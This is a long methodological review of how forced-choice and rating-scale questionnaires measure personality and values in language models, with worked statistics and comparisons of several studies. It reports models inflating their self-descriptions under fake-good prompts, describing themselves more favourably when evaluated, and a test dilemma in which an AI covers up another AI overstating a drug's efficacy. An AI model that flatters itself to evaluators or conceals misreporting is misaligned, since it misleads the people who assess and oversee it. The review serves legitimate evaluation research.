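The overall level matters because it varies from persona to persona. Okada and colleagues drew their personas from a published matrix of correlations between the Big Five. With Neuroticism reversed, all ten correlations are positive, ranging from 0.17 to 0.43 and averaging 0.314, so a persona with one desirable trait tends to have the others too.

We can use this matrix to calculate how well a test could recover the traits if it measured only the differences between them. Okada and colleagues do not report this figure. With five traits that each have a variance of 1, the variance of a persona's average level is

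(1 + 4 × 0.314) / 5 = 0.451

So about 45 percent of the variation in the traits lies in the overall level, and about 55 percent in how each trait differs from the persona's own average. A score that captured the second part perfectly and the first part not at all would correlate with the true trait at

√(1 − 0.451) = 0.74

Calculating this separately for each of the five traits also gives 0.74, and the best weighting of all the differences would not raise it above 0.75.

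The calculation assumes that the statements in each pair have equal discriminations, that the answers contain no noise, and that the correlations among the 50 personas match the matrix they came from. Noise would lower the figure and unequal discriminations would raise it, but it's hard to say by how much because the paper doesn't list the estimated discriminations. Still, a recovery of around 0.7 on this test could mean that the AI models played their personas almost perfectly. The rating scale has no such ceiling, which gives it an advantage in any comparison of recovery under honest instructions.

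Simulations by Bürkner and colleagues provide a check. They generated answers to blocks of three statements from respondents with known traits, and measured reliability as the squared correlation between estimated and true scores. The third column below is our own calculation for a test that measures only differences, using the same method as above but without taking the square root:

| Traits | Correlation between traits | Differences only, no noise | Equally keyed, 9 blocks per trait | Equally keyed, 27 blocks per trait | Mixed keying, 9 blocks per trait |
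|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | not simulated | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | not simulated | 0.91 |

The second row is closest to the personas of Okada and colleagues. With 9 blocks per trait, the simulated reliability was 0.56, a correlation of 0.75 with the true scores. Tripling the number of blocks raised this to 0.85, above the 0.74 level for differences alone. The simulated statements differed considerably in discrimination, and a long enough test can use that variation to estimate the overall level, so 0.74 is not a hard limit for real tests. But Okada and colleagues have 12 comparisons per trait, while even the shorter simulated test has 18.

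The simulated scores also remained partly ipsative. With five traits and nine equally keyed blocks per trait, a true correlation of 0.3 between traits came out as about −0.14. With mixed keying, the estimates had almost no bias.

### Getting the overall level back

The obvious remedy is to add some pairs with opposite keying, such as "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties". In IRT, the information a question gives about a quantity grows with the square of how strongly that quantity affects the answer. In the example above, the overall level affects η nine times as strongly in the oppositely keyed pair (1.27) as in the equally keyed pair with unequal discriminations (0.14). Other things being equal, one oppositely keyed pair like this gives as much information about the overall level as 81 of those equally keyed pairs.

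Other things are not equal, though, because nearly everyone will prefer "Respect others". In a plain choice, the information is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first statement. If p is 98 percent instead of 50, the information falls to about a thirteenth, so the oppositely keyed pair gives about as much information as six of the others. The pair would still be useful if respondents were honest, but when they fake, it mostly measures how good they want to look.

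Bürkner and colleagues conclude that a pair can't be both matched for desirability and oppositely keyed, so simulations that ignore faking exaggerate the benefit of mixed keying. Chawota and colleagues found the same trade-off in real tests. Bürkner and colleagues also note that the negatively worded statements common in mixed-keyed blocks can make the comparison more confusing. This is a problem for people, but perhaps less of one for a language model.

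A tester can score the test twice, with and without a few oppositely keyed pairs. The equally keyed pairs alone give a relative profile, which is harder to fake. Adding the oppositely keyed pairs gives an estimate of the overall level, which is easy to fake. If the overall level jumps under fake-good instructions while the profile stays the same, the respondent is exaggerating all its virtues, which the tester could not see from the equally keyed pairs alone.

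Another remedy is to measure more traits. Bürkner and colleagues recommend using Thurstonian IRT for respondents with a motive to fake only if the test covers a sizable number of traits, and got good results with 30. This works when the traits are mostly unrelated, because each respondent's highs and lows average out and the overall level hardly varies between respondents. If the traits all correlate at 0.3, the overall level accounts for at least 30 percent of the variation in the traits, however many are measured. Scores based on differences between traits can then correlate with the true traits at 0.84 at most. Since desirable traits tend to correlate, adding more virtues to a test of an AI model may not help much.

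A third approach is to include faking in the statistical model. Even matched tests remain open to faking, so *迫选测验中虚假作答行为建模及其在人格测评中的应用* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended Thurstonian IRT with a theory of how people fake their answers. In simulations, the extended model estimated traits more accurately than the ordinary one. In a comparison of honest and faking groups on a Big Five test, it reduced or removed the effects of faking. These results are for people, and it isn't clear whether a language model would fake its answers in the same way.

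### Other scoring models

Thurstonian IRT suits statements that fit better the more of a trait someone has, such as "Make friends easily". A statement such as "I enjoy a party now and then" works differently, because it fits neither a recluse nor someone who goes out every night. For pairs of such statements, psychologists can use the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model, which Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow published in 2005. It treats a choice as accepting one statement and rejecting the other:

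P(first over second) = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the respondent would accept each statement on its own. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the respondent prefers the first statement 73 percent of the time. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out that to use this model, the tester must already know the properties of the statements, usually from people who rated them one at a time. The model therefore suits new tests built from a bank of well-studied statements, while Thurstonian IRT can estimate everything from the choices.

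For blocks of three or more statements, Thurstonian IRT splits a ranking into pairwise comparisons. These are not independent, because each statement appears in more than one of them. If "Make friends easily" appeals to a respondent for reasons unrelated to Extraversion, the respondent will tend to choose it over every other statement in the block. The model therefore allows comparisons that share a statement to have correlated errors. If respondents name only the most and least accurate of four statements, the comparison between the other two is missing. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares filled in the missing answers ten times with plausible values and averaged the resulting estimates.

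Researchers who are interested in the options themselves, not the traits behind them, can use simpler ranking models, which estimate one utility per option. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much an AI model valued a parrot or a sum of money this way. The method works for a single AI model if each option appears in many different comparisons. Okada and colleagues use each statement only once, so their test can't be scored this way.

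### Whether statements work the same way in both formats

The properties of statements can be estimated from ratings and then used to score choices if each statement reflects its trait equally strongly in both formats. Evidence from people suggests that this is only roughly true. Bürkner and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin and Brown, in which the other statements in a block changed the properties of only a small proportion of statements. But they also cite a 2018 study by Guenole and colleagues, in which scores from the two formats correlated at an average of 0.76 and statements reflected their traits differently in each. This suggests that the formats measure slightly different things.

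Noise explains part of the gap between the formats. In Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's data, the median reliability was 0.80 for choices and 0.85 for ratings, so even if both formats measured the same traits, their scores would correlate at only about 0.82. The actual median correlation was 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 0.82 corrects for the noise and gives about 0.85, so the formats agree closely but not perfectly.

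This is more doubtful for language models, because Meyer and colleagues found a directional response bias in the models' ratings. If a model rates both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" highly, its ratings are weak evidence of how strongly either statement reflects Neuroticism. Okada and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the discriminations separately for each format.

### Scoring a few AI models without personas

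Thurstonian IRT needs many respondents who differ from one another. Bürkner and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 2,000, and Okada and colleagues had 900 completed questionnaires because each AI model played 50 personas under two instructions. A study of default self-descriptions usually has far fewer respondents, such as the six models that Li and colleagues compared.

Suppose nine AI models each answered the 30 pairs once, without personas. The statistical model would have to estimate 285 unknowns (60 discriminations, 180 thresholds and 45 trait levels) from 270 answers. The software could still produce scores, but they would depend heavily on the priors. Asking each model 50 times wouldn't solve this, because repeated answers from one model show how much its answers vary, not how well a statement separates respondents with different trait levels.

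One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the discriminations and thresholds from personas and then use them to score the models' default answers. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares similarly used estimates from their sample of 610 people to score the 219 call-center operators. Doing this with AI models assumes that a statement reflects a trait equally strongly when a model plays a character and when it describes itself. That may well be wrong, because a prompt that calls someone extremely sociable gives the model a clear reason to prefer "Make friends easily", while a model without a persona may choose it for reasons that have little to do with Extraversion.

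A simpler option is to compare the models' choices directly, without computing trait scores. If one model chooses the Conscientiousness statement over the Openness statement in all three pairs that combine these traits, in both orders, and another always chooses the Openness statement, they weigh the two traits differently. This comparison doesn't require estimating either model's overall trait levels. It is also safer than interpreting one model's choices alone, because a statement that all the models are equally inclined to choose can't create a difference between them.

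## Testing whether the format reduces a model's flattering skew

Two experiments have directly compared rating scales with forced choice in language models. Okada and colleagues measured how much models could fake their answers while playing invented people, and Li and colleagues compared how models describe themselves in the two formats. Both teams favored forced choice, but neither experiment shows that the format makes a model's answers more honest.

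### Faking while playing a persona

Okada and colleagues tested GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, three sizes of Gemini 2.5, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each model played the same 50 personas. The prompt described each persona in five sentences of adjectives, one sentence per trait, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show the trait's strength.

The model then received one of two instructions from a 1997 study of human faking by Adrian Furnham. The honest instruction was to present itself "as you really are", and the fake-good instruction was to present itself in "the best possible light". Under each instruction, the model rated all 60 statements separately and also compared them in the 30 matched pairs, completing 200 questionnaires in all.

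To measure faking, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score on a trait from its fake-good score. They reversed the sign for Neuroticism, so a positive shift is always a flattering one. The effect size is

d_z = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

On the rating scale, scores shifted in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. The average shift fell for every model, usually to below 0.5, although some models' scores still shifted noticeably.

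Recovery, the correlation between the test scores and the personas' assigned traits, was often lower with matched pairs. For most models it stayed at or above 0.50. Okada and colleagues consider 0.50 acceptable and 0.70 strong, but at 0.50 the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned traits.

Part of this loss may come from the design. The researchers acknowledge that the rating scale collected 60 answers and the pairs only 30. If a 60-answer rating-scale test had a recovery of 0.90, halving its length would lower recovery to about 0.83 by the standard formula for test length. Matched pairs also provide little information about a persona's overall level, unlike the rating scale. So the lower recovery doesn't show that models play their personas less faithfully when they have to choose.

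### What the effect size leaves out

A measured shift close to zero doesn't rule out a true shift large enough to matter. With 50 personas, the margin of error is about ±0.28, and Okada and colleagues treat only shifts of up to 0.2 as negligible.

Random error in the scores also makes d_z smaller, because it increases the standard deviation of the shifts. Suppose faking raises a trait by 0.5 on average, and the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, d_z is 0.96. If the error's standard deviation is 0.6, d_z is 0.56, although the model faked just as much. A format with half as many answers will probably have noisier scores, so some of its apparent resistance to faking may be imprecision.

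Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on the rating scale as comparable to those of people told to fake, but the two effect sizes are calculated differently. Okada and colleagues divide the mean shift by the standard deviation of the shifts (d_z), while the human meta-analyses divide by the standard deviation of the scores (d). If the scores vary equally under both instructions, a d of 0.5 corresponds to a d_z of 1.1 when honest and faked scores correlate at 0.9, and to 0.4 when they correlate at 0.2.

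Neither the shift nor recovery can detect flattery that is already present in the honest answers. If a model made every persona too agreeable by the same small amount under both instructions, the inflation would cancel out of the shift. It would not lower recovery either, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. This could have happened, because the prompt announced a personality questionnaire, and Salecha and colleagues found that such an announcement alone made GPT-4 describe itself more favorably.

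### When every persona gives the same answers

The most serious problem is that the average shift can be zero even if faking erases every persona. Suppose a model responds to the fake-good instruction by forgetting whom it is playing and describing the same ideal person each time. On a rating scale, every persona then gets the same high scores. In matched pairs, both statements fit the ideal person about equally well, so the model keeps answering "about the same" and every persona ends up near the average. Here is what would happen to four made-up personas' scores for Agreeableness:

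| Persona | Honest score, both formats | Faked rating score | Shift | Faked pair score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The rating scale has a d_z of about 2 and the matched pairs have a d_z of zero, even though the model faked in exactly the same way on both and neither set of faked scores contains any information about the personas. The d_z for the pairs is zero because the agreeable personas lost as much as the disagreeable ones gained.

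People's answers converge when they fake. In a supplement to *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (2024), the average rating for one very desirable statement rose from 5.15 to 6.74 when people faked, while the standard deviation fell from 1.44 to 0.51. The experiment by Wetzel and colleagues suggests that matching doesn't prevent this loss of information, because people's honest and faked scores were only weakly correlated even in fully matched blocks.

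Recovery under the fake-good instruction would show whether the same thing happened to the models. If it stayed close to recovery under the honest instruction, the answers still reflected the personas. If it fell towards zero, the small average shift would be meaningless. Okada and colleagues define recovery for both instructions but report it only for the honest one, so their claim that matched pairs largely preserve the personas applies only to answers given under that instruction.

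Because the data are public, anyone can calculate the missing figure without running the models again. A researcher could also subtract one statement's rating from the other's in each matched pair and score the difference as if it were a choice. Two flattering ratings of 7 would become a tie. If the shift disappeared from these artificial choices too, the subtraction would explain the small shifts, and having to choose would not have made the models more honest. If the shift remained, having to choose would have changed their answers.

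### How models describe themselves

Even if the format preserved the personas, we couldn't use the experiment to draw conclusions about a model's default self-description. Okada and colleagues always assigned a persona, and many of the personas had unattractive traits, so the model had a lot of room to make its answers more flattering. A model that already describes itself as kind and diligent has less room to do that, and nobody has told it which unflattering traits to admit.

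Li and colleagues did ask models about themselves. They tested six, all now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In one format, the models saw 120 statements one at a time and rated how similar each was to "your nature as an AI language model". They repeated this ten times at temperature zero. In the other format, they ranked the same statements in blocks of three by similarity to "your nature as an AI".

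For the rankings, a positively keyed statement added 1 point to its trait's score if it ranked first, 0 if second and −1 if third. The scoring was reversed for negatively keyed statements.

The two formats gave broadly similar profiles. Conscientiousness and Agreeableness were high, Openness was moderate, and Neuroticism and Extraversion were lower. There were two main differences:

- On the rating scale, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness were nearly equal. In the rankings, Conscientiousness was clearly higher for most models.
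- Extraversion was low to moderate on the rating scale and much lower in the rankings.

So forced choice did not remove the flattering pattern of high Conscientiousness, high Agreeableness and low Neuroticism. The pattern may be partly accurate, since companies train chatbots to be careful, considerate and calm. But if the rating scale exaggerated these traits, the rankings would probably not reveal it, because they mostly show which traits are higher than others. The experiment also had no fake-good instruction, so it can't show whether the rankings are harder to fake.

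Relative scoring also helps explain the drop in Extraversion. Suppose a model's true levels on a seven-point scale were 6.5 for Conscientiousness, 6.3 for Agreeableness, 6.0 for emotional stability, 5.0 for Openness and 4.0 for Extraversion. Their average is 5.56, so a purely relative score for Extraversion would be −1.56. The model would look very introverted even if it rated itself honestly, although its true Extraversion is in the middle of the scale.

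Li and colleagues suggest that social pressure in the training data inflated the Extraversion ratings and that the rankings corrected this. They may be right that a chatbot has little reason to be extraverted. But because rankings give relative scores, the Extraversion score would have fallen in the same way even if the ratings had not been inflated.

### Why clearer differences are not evidence of accuracy

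Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that forced choice brings out clearer differences between models and between traits. Those differences are useful if they are real, but ranking always separates the statements, because a model that would rate all three equally accurate still has to put one first and one last. If it breaks such ties by position or by a slight difference in desirability, the result can look like a distinctive personality.

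One of their own examples also shows the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings differed considerably from those of the other models, while its rankings were more like theirs. The researchers attribute the difference to measurement error caused by the rating prompt. They may well be right, but they treat differences between models as real when the rankings produce them. Deciding which differences are real requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

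*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) illustrates the danger with a rating scale written for language models. The models described themselves in clearly different ways, but people who judged the models' behavior rarely confirmed the differences.

Stable answers don't show that the format reduces flattering skew either, because a model can give flattering answers consistently. Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found little effect on the rankings' consistency, although Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B became less consistent above 0.7. They varied the temperature only for the rankings, so the result can't show that ratings are more sensitive to it.

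### Forcing an answer to an offensive question

Some of the rankings may not reflect the models' usual answers, because Li and colleagues repeated each question until they got a valid ranking. On the rating scale, a model can rate "insult people" as not at all similar to it. In a block of three unpleasant statements, it has to rank one first, which the prompt defined as "Very similar to me", even if it would rate none of them as true of itself.

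If a model refuses nine times out of ten and ranks the statements on the tenth, the published score rests entirely on an answer the model rarely gives. The accepted answer may be especially unusual at temperature zero, where answers hardly vary.

This probably affects Agreeableness more than most traits. Of the 24 Agreeableness statements, 17 are negatively keyed and describe being unkind, dishonest or the like. Only 6 of the 24 Extraversion statements are negatively keyed, and most of those describe being quiet or reserved. The gap between Conscientiousness and Agreeableness in the rankings could therefore partly depend on which offensive statements the models eventually ranked.

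Popa and colleagues handled missing answers more openly. In a follow-up to their experiment on dark traits, they told models outright to appear ruthless or mentally impaired. For GPT-4.1, between 37 and 61 percent of the answers were missing or blocked by filters, mainly when the model was told to appear impaired to a court. The researchers reported these rates, so readers can see that the scores are based only on the remaining answers.

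### What newer studies add

Several studies from 2026 test parts of the problem, some of them on much newer models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B which of two qualities a future update should improve. Yazan gave the models no persona and told them that nothing was being scored. Each model saw all 496 pairs of the 32 qualities in both orders. On average, honesty won 84.3 percent of its comparisons and pride won 9.7 percent.

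Yazan worded all the qualities positively but did not match them for desirability. An assistant that asks for more honesty makes a better impression than one that asks for more pride, so the ranking may partly reflect what sounds good. Position also affected the choices. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half changed when the two qualities swapped places.

When the update was for "an AI assistant" instead of "you", Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 37.1 percent of the comparisons that included it, up from 17.7 percent. Gemma4-31B's rate of choosing satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1 to 41.9 percent. Because the qualities were the same in both versions, their general desirability can't explain the change. The models seem to hold themselves to a stricter standard of modesty, although they may also rate themselves as needing these improvements less.

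*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to measure how much models flatter themselves. On six evaluations of harmful behavior, models predicted scores 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on capability, where a high score is good. Answers about the generic agent predicted the models' actual behavior at least as well as answers about themselves, which suggests that the more favorable answers did not come from better self-knowledge. The skew appeared without any instruction to fake, but the researchers added this analysis after seeing the results.

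*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the formats directly. It tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations, each with two or more possible responses. The models rated each response on its own, then chose between responses shown in both orders. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers. In the median one, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Chance would be 50 percent.

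So ratings and choices are related but far from interchangeable, even when nobody is trying to fake. They would probably agree less for statements matched on desirability, since a model would often give both statements the same rating. Chetvergov and colleagues studied values and did not match the responses for desirability, so their result doesn't show which format gets more honest answers.

The table shows how these designs differ:

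| Study | Models answer as themselves | Same content in both formats | Matched for desirability | Every question in all orders | Instruction or reason to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okada and colleagues | No | Yes | Closely | No, random order | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Loosely | Yes | No |
| Popa and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, random order | Yes |
| Yazan | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
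| Chetvergov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### A more decisive test

A better experiment could start with the 60 statements that Okada and colleagues selected and present them in three ways:

| Version | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 60 statements, once with 7 as "very accurate" and once with 1 | 120 |
| Matched pairs | Two different sets of 30 pairs, each in both orders | 120 |
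| Mismatched pairs | Two different sets of 30 pairs, each in both orders | 120 |

All three versions contain the same statements and collect the same number of answers. The two kinds of pairs should differ only in how closely their statements match in desirability. Pairing good statements with bad ones would be a poor way to create the mismatch, because such pairs also reveal a respondent's overall level. A better mismatch is "Complete tasks successfully" (rated 9.00) with "Am the life of the party" (6.47), or "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Keep in the background" (4.70). If the matched pairs are harder to fake than these, the matching explains the difference. If both are equally hard to fake, matching adds no protection beyond the pair format.

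Each model would first answer as personas under the honest and fake-good instructions. About 200 personas would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2. The researcher should also tell the model to exaggerate only one trait, such as Conscientiousness, which should produce a large shift on a matched test. If it doesn't, the test is probably too insensitive for a small shift under the fake-good instruction to mean much.

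To compare recovery fairly, the researcher could subtract each persona's average over the five traits, with Neuroticism reversed, from its individual trait scores. Doing the same with the assigned traits would test all three versions on the part of the profile that matched pairs can measure. A small average shift could then have three explanations, which the other results would separate:

| Explanation | Recovery when honest | Recovery when faking | Answers that change with order |
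|---|---|---|---|
| The format prevents faking | High | Nearly as high | Few |
| The format hides faking | High | Much lower | Few, or many ties |
| Noise or position bias dominates | Low | Low | Many |

The share of answers that change with order depends on how the researcher runs the model, so all three versions need the same settings. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61 percent of dilemmas when run through a subscription command-line tool. The share was 39 percent through the ordinary API and 22 percent with reasoning turned on. A researcher who ran the ratings with reasoning and the pairs without it could mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of the format.

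The researcher should also publish the results for each pair, including refusals, not just the averages by trait. If 200 answers move towards a trait and 200 move away from it, the average doesn't change, even though the instruction has clearly affected the model's answers. Popa and colleagues compared each answer under pressure with the same model's baseline answer and counted the changes in each direction.

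The same model would then answer without a persona under three prompts. One would give it no reason to make a good impression, another would imply that its answers affect whether a company uses it, and a third would directly ask it to look good. The researcher could also ask each question twice, once about "you" and once about "a typical AI assistant". If the matched pairs work, the model's choices should change less between prompts than its ratings do, and the gap between "you" and "a typical AI assistant" should be smaller than it is with ratings.

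This part of the test would still be weaker than the part with personas, because nobody knows the correct answers. A model that flattered itself equally in every setting, and flattered other assistants too, would pass. A model might also choose "Complete tasks successfully" over "Am the life of the party" because the first describes it accurately and the second doesn't, so a preference for desirable statements doesn't prove flattery.

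## Measuring values by choices between two defensible options

A model can rate honesty, care and freedom all as very important without contradicting itself. Only a conflict between them shows which one the model puts first, for instance when an honest answer would hurt someone. Researchers who study values often most want to know this order, so purely relative scores are less of a drawback here than in a personality test.

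People also tend to give high ratings to everything they approve of. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 experts to rate the importance of 48 principles for AI in teaching, on a scale from 1 to 9. The median rating was 9 in seven of the eight subject areas, so the ratings did little to rank the principles.

### Equally defensible or equally attractive

Okada and colleagues matched their personality statements by measured desirability. In most tests of values, the authors instead write a dilemma and judge for themselves that both options are defensible.

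Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios for GYROval, Didenko and colleagues' benchmark of cultural values, and three experts screened them. The published materials don't give the experts' criteria or say how often they agreed. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write dilemmas with no definite right answer. Human annotators reviewed 150 of them, but checked only whether the values listed for each action supported that action.

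One of two defensible options can still sound kinder, more cautious or closer to what an AI company would want, and the two can also differ in style. In GYROval, the second option is longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contains nearly twice as many hedging expressions. It is also usually the option that counts towards the score, so a model that chose options only for their cautious wording would appear to hold the values those options express.

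### Telling a priority from an attractive wording

Suppose a test pairs "It is important to take care of people you are close to" with "It is important to do things your own way". The first resembles an item in a questionnaire given to models in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024). Suppose also that people rate how good each statement would sound coming from an AI assistant, and that the first averages 8.5 out of 9 and the second 6.5.

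A model chooses the care statement 80 percent of the time, averaged over both orders. It may put care before freedom, or it may just prefer whichever statement sounds better. A simple equation contains both possibilities:

log-odds of choosing care = v + w × g

Here v is the model's priority for care over freedom, g is the desirability of the care statement minus that of the freedom statement, and w is how strongly desirability affects the choice. To separate v from w, the tester needs pairs with different gaps. "It is important to let people make their own decisions" might be rated 8.5, which gives a matched pair. Replacing the care statement with "It is important to put family before strangers", rated 6.5, reverses the gap. This is how often three imaginary models would choose care:

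| Pair | Gap (g) | Real priority (v = 1.4, w = 0) | Wording only (v = 0, w = 0.7) | Some of each (v = 0.7, w = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Matched | 0 | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Reversed | −2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The tester can distinguish the models using the other two pairs, but not the original one. With many pairs, the tester can plot the log-odds against the gap and fit a straight line. Its slope is w, and its height at a gap of zero is v.

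Asking the model how important each statement is would not solve the problem, because a model that favors attractive statements would probably rate them as more important too. The tested model shouldn't supply the desirability ratings either. If it really puts care first, it may rate statements about care as more desirable, so matching statements on its ratings could remove evidence of that priority along with the bias toward attractive statements.

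Rewording a statement can also change which value it expresses. For example, "doing things your own way" is about your own freedom, while "letting people make their own decisions" is about other people's. The tester therefore needs several statements for each value. The main value tests for language models don't match their options for desirability, which affects how much we can conclude from their results.

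### Utilities from choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid causing global devastation, and did not try to make the options equally attractive. They modeled each outcome's utility as a Thurstonian bell curve with its own average and spread. To ask fewer questions, they fitted the utilities repeatedly, each time then asking mostly about outcomes that seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

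They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent. The method also works on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

So the choices are far from random, although a model could be just as coherent by always picking the most desirable option.

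Autenrieth's second experiment shows how this could happen. GPT-5.1 compared 144 teaching scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, ten times each. Its preferences were 99.78 percent free of cycles, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 percent of them. But each of the 48 principles had one scenario that followed it, one neutral scenario and one that contradicted it. Two-thirds of the pairs therefore compared scenarios of different kinds, and a model could be very consistent just by recognizing good teaching. The three variants seem more likely to make the desirable choice obvious, though Autenrieth presents them as a protection against social desirability.

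Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is a set of exchange rates between human lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This rate depends both on how strongly the model prefers one country's lives and on a, which measures how much the number of lives affects its choices. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that the two values of b differ by a × ln(10), or 2.3a. If each utility has a spread of 1 and a is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95 percent of the time. If a is 0.3, it would do so only 69 percent of the time, but the exchange rate would still be ten to one. A mild preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the number of people has little effect on the model's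 choices.

### Ranking values by the dilemmas they win

Chiu and colleagues studied which values guide a model when there is some reason to take a dangerous action. They took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, contains over 10,000 dilemmas, of which they used 3,000. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has been overstating how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this supports truthfulness, while covering it up supports collaboration and the protection of terminally ill children who need the drug.

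Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each action with the values behind it. The researchers treated each choice as a match between the values on the two sides and rated the values with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A value gains points when the model being tested chooses an action with that label, and gains more if the values it beats have high ratings.

All the flagship models ranked privacy first or second. Creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently near the bottom. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

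These rankings may partly reflect which actions each value supports. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the dilemmas, explains that one action can carry several values and several labels for risky behavior. If a model chooses an action because of one value, the action's other values gain points too. Chiu and colleagues found that choices labeled with creativity were 2.89 times as likely to involve power-seeking as choices without that label, while the figure for truthfulness was 0.22. A model that avoided whatever looked dangerous would therefore tend to rank truthfulness high and creativity low, even if it did not disfavor creativity itself.

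The models' disagreement over care is more informative. They all faced the same dilemmas with the same labels, so the wording alone can't explain it, though differences in how strongly they avoid risky-looking actions could.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important. The rankings from these answers correlated at −0.115 and −0.318 with the rankings from the dilemmas. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The researchers conclude that asking models about their values does not predict what they choose in risky situations. Part of the gap could arise because the dilemmas often tie privacy to a concrete harm, while the direct questions only name the value.

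### Stable rankings and shifting scores

GYROval measures two cultural dimensions taken from international surveys, sacred versus secular values and obedience versus emancipation. The score is the share of choices that favor the secular or emancipative side. Didenko and colleagues created one scenario for each of the 224 combinations of seven themes, eight narrower values and four roles (a 225th scenario is an accidental duplicate). The four roles are giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging another person's behavior.

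Across the 20 models, the average score was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behavior. The average also varied by theme, from 0.549 for scientific themes to 0.756 for family themes. Both differences exceed 20 percent of the scale, so a single score means little unless we know which roles and themes it covers.

The order of the models was more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under different conditions, where 1 means the same order every time:

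| What changed | Obedience–emancipation | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language (English or Russian, 11 models) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature (11 models) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these are above chance, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the rank order is stable. For roles, this is mainly true at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions, while a smaller model, T-lite, moved from 19th to 4th on obedience–emancipation. Some of this movement is unavoidable because each role has different scenarios. The researchers estimate that even perfectly stable models would reach only 0.56 for roles on the sacred–secular dimension.

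The fixed order of the options could also make the rankings look stable, because a model that consistently preferred the second option, or hedged wording, would rank high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues report finding no substantial order effects in a pilot, but they have no record of its size or which models it included.

### Ranking versions of Schwartz's questionnaires

Many studies of values in language models use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and nature), on opposite sides. The usual questionnaires describe people who consider something important, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them.

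Researchers don't yet seem to have given models a best–worst version, in which the respondent picks the most and least important of several values. The closest equivalent is a ranking test by Zheng, Ren and colleagues in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026). They wrote 140 moral statements based on Schwartz's theory and had 35 people sort them into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with only eight in the highest. Twelve models ranked all 140 statements, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns.

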